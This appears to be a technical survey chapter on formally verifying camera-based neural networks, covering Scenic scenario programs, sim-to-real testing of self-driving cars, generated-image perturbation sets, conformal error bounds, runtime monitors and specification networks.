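*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated results with those of a real car, a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving software Apollo. The simulator used a detailed copy of a Californian test track, built from laser scans and photographs.

The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The team chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

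| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe settings all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 62.5% of track runs, including one where the car hit the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 93.3% of track runs. Simulation was useful for choosing tests, since a random case would have had only about a 2% chance of being unsafe in the simulator. But the percentages come from very few runs. Even if the eight runs in the first row were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

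Individual runs differed considerably. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. In another, the simulator gave 5.85 m, but one track run came within 1.94 m. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown.

To measure the gap more precisely, the team re-simulated four of the track runs with the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. Real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 units apart, while repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 units apart. A limit on this distance would allow some guarantees to carry over from simulation to the track. But there is no safety margin left if the simulated car stays 2.5 m from the pedestrian and the real car may be 5 m from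 its simulated position. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation isn't accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

The experiment is also only weak evidence that the simulator's sensor data are realistic. Of the six unsafe track runs, the team blamed four on planning, one on a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement and one, the collision, on a failure to detect the pedestrian. Apollo also detected obstacles from laser measurements, so the track test didn't check whether a camera network responds to rendered images as it would to real photographs.

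### Finding a program's scenes in real recordings

Datasets for self-driving cars often list the position, heading and type of every object in each photograph. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that tests whether such a labelled scene is in the support of a Scenic program. An engineer who finds a failure in simulation can then look for matching photographs and check whether the network fails on them too.

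The algorithm turns each line of the program into mathematical constraints and gives them to a solver. For the program above, it would check that the ego car is on the road and then look for a kerb point 0.2 to 0.6 m from the parked car. The point isn't in the labels, so any point that satisfies the constraints will do. The algorithm also has to try different ways of matching the labelled cars to "parked" and "other".

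The team used an algorithm to search 700 labelled street photographs from Boston for five scenarios, such as a pedestrian facing the car in an intersection. Three people did the same search by eye and agreed on 49 matches. The algorithm found all 49 and 20 more. Twelve of the extra matches were correct ones that the people had missed, and the other eight were wrong because of faulty labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the pavement beside it.

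*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video, where the objects' behaviour must also match the program. On 20 clips, the algorithm was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the language model GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 3.5. The algorithm received labels, whereas the two language models had to interpret the video, and newer models may well do better. With eight objects, there can be 40,320 ways to pair them with those in the program, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit.

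The same check can measure one kind of coverage. If recordings from normal operation contain scenes outside the support, the program leaves out scenes that occur in practice. A match shows only that the program allows that arrangement of objects, and the simulator's image may still look quite different from the photograph.

### An industry standard and programs written by language models

The standards organisation ASAM publishes OpenSCENARIO, a related language for the car industry. Its older XML format is best suited to replaying fixed movements. ASAM (2024) describes the newer language, now at version 2.1, as constraint-based. The user states what should happen and limits values such as speeds and durations, so one description covers a family of scenarios. These limits define a set without probabilities, which suits a "for every scene" specification. According to ASAM's *Normative references*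 (2024), the language is also designed to support definitions of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle has to work.

Language models can now draft scenario programs from ordinary text. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well models of different sizes write driving scenarios in Scenic, and *Chat2Scenic* (2026) describes a system that looks up reference material and builds a scenario in several rounds. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn collision reports into Scenic programs for a driving benchmark. The programs still had minor errors in spatial relations and complex behaviours.

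Such errors matter because a wrong program often still runs. If a model writes "behind parked" instead of "ahead of parked" in line 6, Scenic generates plausible scenes without any warning, and every test covers the wrong situation. When the crash report includes measured positions, an engineer could use the matching algorithm to check whether the program allows the crash it is meant to describe.

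Chang and colleagues also specify the required behaviour. A car may have to cross a lane line to avoid a fallen scooter rider, so no single rule is right for every scene. They rank the rules and give each a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking the collision rule alone scores 8, while breaking the other three scores 6, so avoiding a collision always comes first.

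### What the simulator's artists decide

Scenic expresses geometry well. "Half a metre from the kerb", "facing the wrong way" and "pulls out when the ego car is within 15 m" can each be written in a line or two of code with a precise meaning. These situations would be very hard to describe with pixel formulas or unnamed latent variables.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues state that parameters such as "time" and "weather" "have no semantics in Scenic", so Scenic passes the word "rain" to the simulator, whose designers have decided how the drops, the wet road and the sky look. In the taxiing study, X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the setting reached about 25%, so the researchers started their range there. A program that allowed 0% to 20% would have appeared to test light rain but shown only dry weather.

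| Phrase | Defined by the program | Decided by the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "parked near the kerb" | position and heading | the shape and surface of the car |
| "at dusk" | a time of day | sky colour, shadows, street lights |
| "in the rain" | a word or a percentage | drops, reflections, spray |
| "worn lane markings" | nothing, unless the simulator has a setting for them | the paint on the road |

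The same Scenic program can run in different driving simulators. Its support may be identical in each, but the images differ, so the network can pass in one simulator and fail in another. Test reports therefore need to include the simulator's name and version as well as the program.

Another advantage of leaving the picture to the simulator is that it can include effects the engineer didn't think of. The taxiing program didn't specify the aircraft's shadow, but X-Plane drew it from the time of day and the clouds, so the search could find the problem.

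Even a geometric word such as "visible" may not have its everyday meaning. In the 2020 version of Scenic, an object counts as visible if it is within a certain distance and angle of the camera, even if something else hides it. In the example program, the ego car may be directly behind the parked car, which can then completely hide the car ahead of it. Scenic accepts this scene, but a specification that the network must report both cars would require it to report a car that the image doesn't show. For their scenes of overlapping cars, Fremont, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the farther car 1.25 to 2.75 m to one side, so that part of it stayed in view.

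## From generated images to real ones: when a guarantee carries over

A modelled set of images can leave out images the camera will take (poor coverage), in which case a successful proof guarantees less than it appears to. It can also contain images that could never occur (poor validity). These mainly cause false alarms, because the verifier may return one of them as a counterexample. Images whose required output is wrong are worse, since a network can satisfy the specification only by giving the wrong output for them.

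If a network is proven to behave correctly on a whole set of images, it behaves correctly on every real image in that set, even if the set also contains impossible ones. In the simplest transfer argument, one therefore adds images to the set to improve coverage and accepts more false alarms in return.

### Widening the set

Let G(s) be the set of images that a generator can produce for state s. Suppose every image x that the real camera could take in that state lies within distance d of some image g in G(s). The verifier then checks the widened set

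W(s) = {g + e : g in G(s), ‖e‖ ≤ d}

The real image x equals g + (x − g), and x − g has length at most d, so x is in W(s). Any property proved for all of W(s) therefore holds for x.

In a closed loop, the argument repeats at every step. If the taxiing aircraft's state is in the computed reachable set, its next picture is in the widened set. The real steering angle is then within the computed bounds, so the next state is in the next reachable set. This requires the assumption about d to hold in every state the aircraft can reach.

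Usually, d is too large, because it has to cover the worst real image. The widening also adds an input for every pixel value, so the verifier has to handle a pixel ball again. The taxiing network would go from four inputs to 132. The best taxiing model that Akinwande and colleagues trained has a root mean square error of 0.032 per pixel on new simulator images. The largest pixel difference can't be smaller than the root mean square, so an L∞ ball around these generated images needs a radius of at least 0.032. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off course with smaller changes than that. For the colour driving images, the same reasoning gives a radius of at least 0.118, nearly four times the usual 8/255.

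These distances also only measure the gap to a simulator, and the gap to a real camera is probably larger.

Comparing the controller's actions instead of the pixels helps, and Geng and colleagues do this in part when they train their camera model. If the actions for the real and generated images never differ by more than some amount, the verifier can widen the action bounds by that amount and needs no extra inputs. But this condition must hold for every real image, which no finite sample can prove.

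### What 10,000 test images can show

A sample can limit how often the assumption fails. Fix d, collect n new real images independently, and count a miss whenever an image is further than d from every generated image for its state. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

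With no miss in 10,000 images, p is at most about 0.03%. The taxiing analysis covers 16 control steps, with one picture a second for 16 seconds. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance of leaving the model during the run is at most 16 × 0.03%, or about 0.5%. If the proof holds for the widened set, the aircraft is safe in at least 99.5% of runs.

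The bound weakens quickly with more misses or more pictures per run. Three misses in the 10,000 images would raise the limit on p to about 0.08% and the limit for a run to 1.2%. The braking car takes 238 pictures in 11.9 seconds, so its limit for a run is 7% even with no misses. Lowering the taxiing limit to one run in a million would take about 48 million images without a miss.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

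- Images in operation follow the same distribution as the test images. A sample taken in dry weather gives no limit on the miss rate in rain.
- The test images are independent. A camera taking 30 pictures a second collects 10,000 in under six minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
- The engineers know the true state for each test image, so that they compare it with generated images for the right position and heading.
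- Nobody used the test images to train or adjust the generator.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet because it must hold at each of the 16 steps. Suppose the only images outside the model are those of one puddle, which make up 0.02% of all images from the runway. A run that starts just before the puddle will almost always include it. Testing whole runs avoids this problem, provided the test runs start and unfold as real ones will. With 625 independent runs of 16 images each and no misses, the formula gives 3/625, or about 0.5% per run. This is the same limit from the same number of images, but the images within a run no longer have to be independent or follow one distribution.

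### Conformal bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction chooses the distance from data instead of fixing it in advance. It sorts N measured errors from smallest to largest and uses the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. If a new error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the order, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 60 errors and α = 5%, the rank is 58, so the bound is the third-largest error.

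In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) avoided modelling the camera by training small controllers to imitate an image-based controller using only the state. They computed reachable sets for the small controllers and widened these sets by a conformal bound on the difference between the small controllers and the original. For a simulated pendulum, they proved safe 79% of the regions that simulation had found safe when they widened the paths, but only 41% when they widened the control actions. A wider range of actions enlarges every later set, whereas widening the paths enlarges each set only once. The bound applies to a starting state drawn at random, so a few starts in a region marked safe may still fail. They acknowledge that relying on samples from a fixed distribution weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

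A network's errors often depend on the system's state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the error bound vary with the state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) develops this further by dividing the states into regions and recording each run's largest error in each region. Each region gets its own conformal bound and its own chance of failure, and the chances add up to 5%. By the union bound, at least 95% of runs then stay within all the bounds, and an ordinary reachability tool can treat the errors as worst-case noise.

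Using the largest error per run matters a great deal for long runs. In one test, an underpowered car has to climb a hill in 90 steps, and the bounds are computed from 1,500 simulated runs. A separate bound for each step could fail at most 0.05/90 of the time, or once in 1,800. It would have to be the 1,501st smallest of only 1,500 errors, so no finite bound would exist. With seven regions, the method gave finite bounds that held in 95.2% of 2,000 further runs. The reachable sets had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method with time-varying bounds, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

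The images in this test were blurred, although the network's training images were not. The guarantee still held because the calibration runs, which were used to compute the bounds, had the same blur. The method can therefore handle conditions that are new to the network, but only if the calibration runs include them. All the data came from simulation, so a real car would need new calibration runs with its own camera.

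A detector that only reports whether it sees an obstacle has no error size to bound. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. It then widens each interval, because the rate can change within a bin. In the paper's synthetic example, the chance of detection falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m, and an interval around the average of 50% could exclude both values. Without the widening, the computed range for the car's safety contained the true value only when the bins were very small. The amount of widening comes from a fitted curve, and the theorem assumes that this curve doesn't understate the real variation. Like the Markov chain of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the model treats successive errors as independent.

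### Measuring the gap to reality

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) describes a system that inserts virtual obstacles into a real car's camera images. It measures the gap in the images, the vision network's output and the final braking. The car stopped without a collision for both the real obstacle and its virtual copy, but its path differed slightly between the two. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) separates the gaps in perception, actuation and overall behaviour by running a small physical car in four settings, from pure simulation to fully real driving.

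Measurements of images alone often come in a form that a transfer argument can't use. *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) uses the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare 10,000 real images from a model town with 6,000 simulated ones per map. The score shows clear differences between the two collections as a whole, but it can't supply d because it doesn't give the distance from any single real image to its nearest simulated one.

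Physical tests can check the final result directly, though usually with few runs. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot with a verified safety shield drove 18 episodes indoors without a collision. With the shield off, the collision rate was 27.8%. The shield seems to help, but by the formula above, 18 runs without a collision only show that the true rate is below about 15%. The guarantee also depends on properly calibrated safety sensors. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compares virtual and physical tests of self-driving models, concludes that real-world testing is still necessary.

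### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives such monitors from the verified model. They check whether the model allows the observed measurements and control decisions, and switch to a fallback controller if it doesn't. A proof may rest on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the monitors' confidence values using a logical formula that states which assumptions the proof needs. In two case studies, the combined value was better calibrated than the separate ones, meaning it more closely matched how often the assumptions held.

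For a generator, a monitor could search for the generated image nearest to the camera picture and raise an alarm if it is further away than d. If the search covers all states, the monitor can accept a picture that matches an image generated for the wrong position. It can't limit the search to the true state, because the system relies on the camera to estimate that state. A second source of position, such as satellite navigation, would allow the monitor to compare the picture with images generated for the measured position.

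The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. When the taxiing filter of Păsăreanu and colleagues rejects a reading, as it does about 18% of the time, the system takes another. If the readings were independent, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be about one in 30 million. They aren't independent, so a real system needs a fallback, such as stopping. False alarms can also be frequent even when the error rate is low. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.01% of normal images interrupts the system about every five and a half minutes.

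### How often generated test images are invalid

The best evidence on validity comes from software testing, where tools generate images to make a classifier fail. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge the output of five such tools, which started from images of the digit 5 or photographs of a pizza. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the percentage of images that people judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their original label.

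| Tool | What it changes | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels (patches, light) | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels (slight noise) | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | latent variables | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | a generator's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | the outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

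The two tools that use generative models produced MNIST digits that nearly always looked like digits, but over 40% of them were no longer 5s. On house numbers, 91% of Sinvad's valid images had changed label, so most of the failures it reported were false alarms. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad does worse than Feature Perturbations on the harder datasets because it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

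Some of the samples behind these rates were small. Two people judged each image, and the study dropped images on which they disagreed about validity, which left only ten of Sinvad's photographs. The rates would be lower for random points in a latent region, because the tools search for images on which the classifier's answer changes, and the true label often changes there too. But a verifier also searches for the worst image in its set, so its counterexamples may have the same problem. A tester can discard a bad image afterwards, but an engineer who wants to remove one from a proof has to redraw the latent region.

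Software can do some of this checking, but not reliably. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators. Each uses an autoencoder trained on the original data and rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. One of them rejected 59 of 99 readable MNIST digits from DLFuzz, apparently because slight noise had made the black background uneven. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people had judged meaningless. Neither validator checks the label, so both accepted a house number that had started as a 5 and that people read as a 1.

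## Does a generator solve the specification problem or move it?

A generator lets engineers verify a network against changes that no short formula describes, such as snow, fog or a turning head. A sceptic can reply that this only moves the problem. The engineers couldn't write down which images the camera will take, so they trained the generator to produce them, and now they can't say whether it produces the right ones.

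### The argument step by step

Let S be the set of generated images, C the images that the real camera will take in operation, and P the required property. The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. The proof shows that P holds for every image in S.
2. People need P to hold for every image in C.
3. No proof shows that S contains C.
4. The value of the proof therefore depends on a judgement about S and C, which is as hard as the one the generator was meant to replace.

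Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 is mostly true, though a manufacturer can shrink C by making a narrower claim. A claim about taxiing in daylight on one dry runway covers far fewer images than a claim about taxiing in general.

Step 3 holds whenever a physical camera takes the pictures, because C then has no mathematical definition that a proof could compare with S. Sampling real images can put an upper bound on how often they fall outside S, but it can't show that none do. The step fails when software produces the images. For example, if a photo app rotates stored pictures with a known interpolation routine, a formula for that routine describes exactly the images the app will produce.

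Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps, which show that a judgement remains but not that it is as hard as before. A pixel ball of the usual size is already known to exclude fog altogether, whereas a generator trained on fog may include it.

But a set's name can be broader than its contents. The benchmark "Real-world distribution shifts" in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) joins a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the only change the generator makes is shear.

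### What a generator makes easier

Defenders of generators point out that every formal proof rests on a model of the world. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* lists three inputs to any formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. Wu and colleagues concede the "obvious limitation" that their guarantee is only as good as the generator. They add that a mismatch between specification and reality is "common (and often unavoidable)" in formal verification. Industrial verification teams, they note, keep revising their specifications with the people who build the product.

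This comparison makes generators look better than they are, though. In the classic successes, such as device drivers, the environment model can include all the real behaviour by allowing too much. For example, it might let signals arrive in any order, including orders that never occur. For a camera, a model that allows everything would include every possible image, and no useful network would meet its specification on all of them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that an overly permissive model of rush-hour traffic would produce too many false alarms, and that it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model needs. A learned generator can leave out real images as well as add impossible ones, so it lacks the safety of a model that only allows too much.

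A second defence is that people can inspect a few latent variables but not thousands of pixel ranges. With four latent variables and ten values for each, there are 10,000 images, which take one person about 28 hours to inspect at ten seconds per image. With 32 latent variables, the same grid has 10³² images, which is too many to inspect. Looking through a set of images also doesn't show which ones are missing from it.

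Most latent variables have no names, apart from physically grounded ones such as the sun's altitude. Even when a variable has a name, the generated images may be wrong. The specification "all altitudes from 0° to 90°" still describes the generator's inputs correctly if the shadows are wrong in every generated sunset.

Engineers can also test and improve a generator separately from the network it will help to verify. They can compare it with new photographs, find a missing condition and add training images, and then use the same generator for every later version of the network. A verifier can also check the generator itself, which is the purpose of the vehicle-distance benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. For a small range of requested distances, the distance a second network estimates from the generated picture must stay within a slightly wider range. But the second network is the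 discriminator from the generator's own GAN. If both had been trained on pictures whose distance labels were 2 m too long, their distances would match but both would be wrong.

The network under test can share the generator's gaps in the same way. Suppose the network fails on 1% of real images, and the generator can't produce 1% of them. If the two gaps are unrelated, the generator can produce about 99% of the images on which the network fails, so a complete verifier would find a failure. But if neither has learned from night scenes, the two gaps may consist of the same images. In that case, the proof succeeds even though the network fails on 1% of real images.

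This problem affects failed proofs less than successful ones. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in learned models of the world also occurred in real systems, so a counterexample can point to a real fault. They write that a successful proof holds for the real system only "to the extent that this model is faithful".

A generator moves the judgement involved in writing a specification, but it can make part of that judgement testable. For that, the generator's inputs need names, and its training data should come from a different source than that of the network being verified.

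### Three tests for a perturbation set

Three questions help to show whether a set has made the judgement easier or only hidden it: whether a person can say which conditions the set covers, whether anyone can check that it contains the real images, and whether the required output is what people want for every image in it. For a physical camera, checking that the set contains the real images means measuring on samples. The table applies these questions to the sets used so far, including the sets of possible estimates that replace images.

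| Set | Can a person name the conditions? | Can anyone check containment? | Is the required output right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | Yes, but they match no natural change | Yes, and most real changes fall outside | At small radii; at 0.4, some digits change |
| Rotation, scaling, shifts | Yes, in degrees, percentages or pixels | On samples; corners and fine detail differ from a real camera's | If the range stops before a 6 becomes a 9 |
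| Brightness, contrast, blur | Yes, but someone has to relate the numbers to weather | On samples; shadows and glare fall outside | Until objects disappear |
| Reconstructed 3D scene | Camera positions, in the light at the time of capture | By taking new photographs at the site | Yes, if the geometry is accurate |
| Generator with unnamed latent variables | No | Only by searching for the closest generated image | Uncertain, because the label can change within the region |
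| Generator with named inputs | Yes, for the named inputs | On photographs taken at known values | If each picture matches its inputs |
| Bounded estimation errors | Only as errors in metres or degrees | On samples, with a few numbers per image | Yes, as a rule for the whole system |
| Scenario program | Positions, yes; the simulator decides what "rain" means | Positions, against labelled recordings; appearance is harder | Mostly, though a required object may be hidden |

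Named inputs also help with the second test. An engineer can take a photograph at a measured position and sun altitude, generate the image for those exact values and compare the two. With unnamed variables, the engineer has to search the region for the best match, and a good match may come from a point that represents a different condition.

Sets of estimation errors are the easiest to check, because the engineer compares a few numbers instead of pictures. But an operator can't use "every estimate within 0.5 m of the truth" to decide whether to drive in fog until someone has measured the errors in fog.

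### What people can specify about the output

The third test depends on being able to write down the required output. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties of networks that people can state formally. Some, such as monotonicity, involve no judgement about what a picture shows. If two loan applicants differ only in income and the network approves the poorer one, it must also approve the richer one. The wildfire detector's rule that a stronger fire must never lower the score has the same form.

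Perception is much harder. If a network imitates human perception, as an object detector does, Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification of its task "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They recommend specifying the whole system instead. For automatic braking, the requirement is

at all times, if the car is moving, then distance(car, obstacle) > Δ

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. This avoids defining what an obstacle looks like, and the closed-loop proofs for taxiing and braking take the same approach. It settles the output side, but the proof still needs a model of the pictures the camera takes at each distance.

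For the network itself, they propose a condition called semantic robustness. If two scenes s and s′ are similar and R renders them as images, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) should be similar too. They say much work remains on describing scenes and rendering. The condition is also too strict if "similar" outputs have to be the same class. A car can leave the picture in a series of tiny steps, each scene similar to the one before, so the network could never switch from "car" to "no car".

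### A second network as the judge

Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, but a network can learn to recognise one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore allow a specification to refer to another network, g, which they call a specification network. For a driving network f, the rule becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

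The verifier turns both networks into one set of constraints and searches for an image x on which g outputs "yes" and f doesn't output a command to slow down.

Mistakes by g cause the familiar problems of coverage and validity. If g misses a stop sign half covered in snow, the rule requires nothing of f for that image, so the proof doesn't cover that case. If g mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the rule requires f to brake for the advertisement.

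A specification network can also determine which images count as realistic. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder for this and apply the rule only to images that it reconstructs with an error of at most ε.

They tested three properties on handwritten digits and small traffic signs:

- When g recognises a class, f gives the same class.
- On images that the autoencoder accepts, f is confident in its answer.
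- Two separately designed networks give nearly the same outputs.

All 2,200 tasks used tiny networks, with at most 35 neurons per hidden layer. The verifier proved the first property in all 50 traffic-sign tasks that tested it. It found a counterexample in all the remaining tasks except one, which timed out. Xie and colleagues hadn't trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the many counterexamples aren't surprising.

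The 50 proofs are more surprising because they cover every possible 16 × 16 image, including pure noise, where there is little reason to expect two separately trained networks to agree. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the result. Another possible explanation is that g never outputs "yes", which would make any rule beginning "if g outputs yes" automatically true. Such a proof means little unless we know how many real signs g recognises.

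The autoencoder improved the counterexamples. Without it, the verifier mostly returned random noise, and the researchers found no counterexample that looked close to the original digits. The examples they show from the version with the autoencoder look much more like digits. However, Riccio and Tonella found that autoencoders are an unreliable way to judge realism.

Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust that g recognises what people recognise. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. Many people could then examine the same reference network, but a manufacturer could also train its own network to agree with the reference network's mistakes.

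The verifier has to analyze g as well as f, so g must also be small enough for current tools. In the traffic-sign tasks for the first property, g had three hidden layers of five neurons each. A network that small may well be less reliable than f, the network it is used to check. If a more reliable g were available and fast enough, the manufacturer could put it in the car.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

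Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use a much larger judge without having to verify all of it. Their judge is CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers, and a picture and a fitting caption get lists that point in similar directions. Averaging the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" gives a direction for the concept "metallic". A typical rule is

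if f(x) = truck, then wheels > ears

where "wheels > ears" means that the picture's list is closer in direction to "wheels" than to "ears".

To keep CLIP's image network out of the proof, they fit a linear map from the classifier's own features w to CLIP's numbers, z = Mw + d. If q₁ and q₂ are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1, the rule requires

z · q₁ > z · q₂

The length of z cancels out of the comparison, so the condition is linear in w. The classifier's last layer is also linear, and each check takes at most a few seconds.

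The test used a ResNet18 that classifies 96.73% of test images correctly into ten classes. The proofs covered boxes in which each of the 512 features ranges from its lowest to its highest value in a group of images. Mangal and colleagues report that the rules hold only in small regions. In the larger boxes for "truck", the rule "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" failed by much more. Every rule held in three of the smallest boxes, but each of those boxes contained a single point.

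Some failures may have little relevance to real trucks. The features can vary independently within a box, as pixels do in a pixel ball, so a counterexample may combine features in a way that no image does. Mangal and colleagues often attributed violations to such noise. They also say that no one knows how to represent the realistic inputs soundly and completely, which is the original specification problem. New photographs can also fall outside a box, because its limits come from a finite collection.

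The proofs are "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that CLIP and the linear map give to each concept. CLIP's interpretation looks reasonable on average. On test images of trucks, nearly all the expected rules held at high rates, except those involving text. The map is weaker, since it explains about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly from the image, but misclassified it as a ship when given the classifier's features through the map, because those features were its only input.

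### Requirements in plain language

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user type a requirement such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". The system then works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description, draws a box around the beak.
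3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a specification that changes only the pixels in the box, and an ordinary verifier checks it.

On bird photographs, the language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of cases and the operation in 95% to 98%. Finding the object in the picture was harder, and the box around it was right in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the settings. In 83% of cases, at least one of the settings gave a correct box, but the system would still need a way to choose it. The researchers judged all these results by hand. They also show a counterexample for one photograph but don't report how many requirements the verifier proved or refuted.

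The approval step is essential because the detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. It is also a sensible step to give to a person, who can see at a glance whether a box surrounds a beak but would find it much harder to judge a latent region. However, someone has to approve every image, and the proof covers only the images they approve.

The approval also covers only the box, not the rest of the translation. The language model must choose from nine operations, which include adding noise and changing brightness but not blur or fog. In one example in its instructions, a user asks for a correct answer "even if the cars are not clear". The expected translation is "add noise", so a user who meant fog would get a proof about noise.

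The translation can also change the required output. The user asks for the bird to be "classified correctly", but Elboher and colleagues' specification for this example requires only that the network give the same answer as it did for the original photograph. Their bird classifier is right on 74.58% of images. For the other quarter, a successful proof would guarantee that the network keeps giving the wrong answer. Using the true label in the specification would fix this. Showing the user the chosen operation and required output along with the box would make both kinds of mistake easier to catch.
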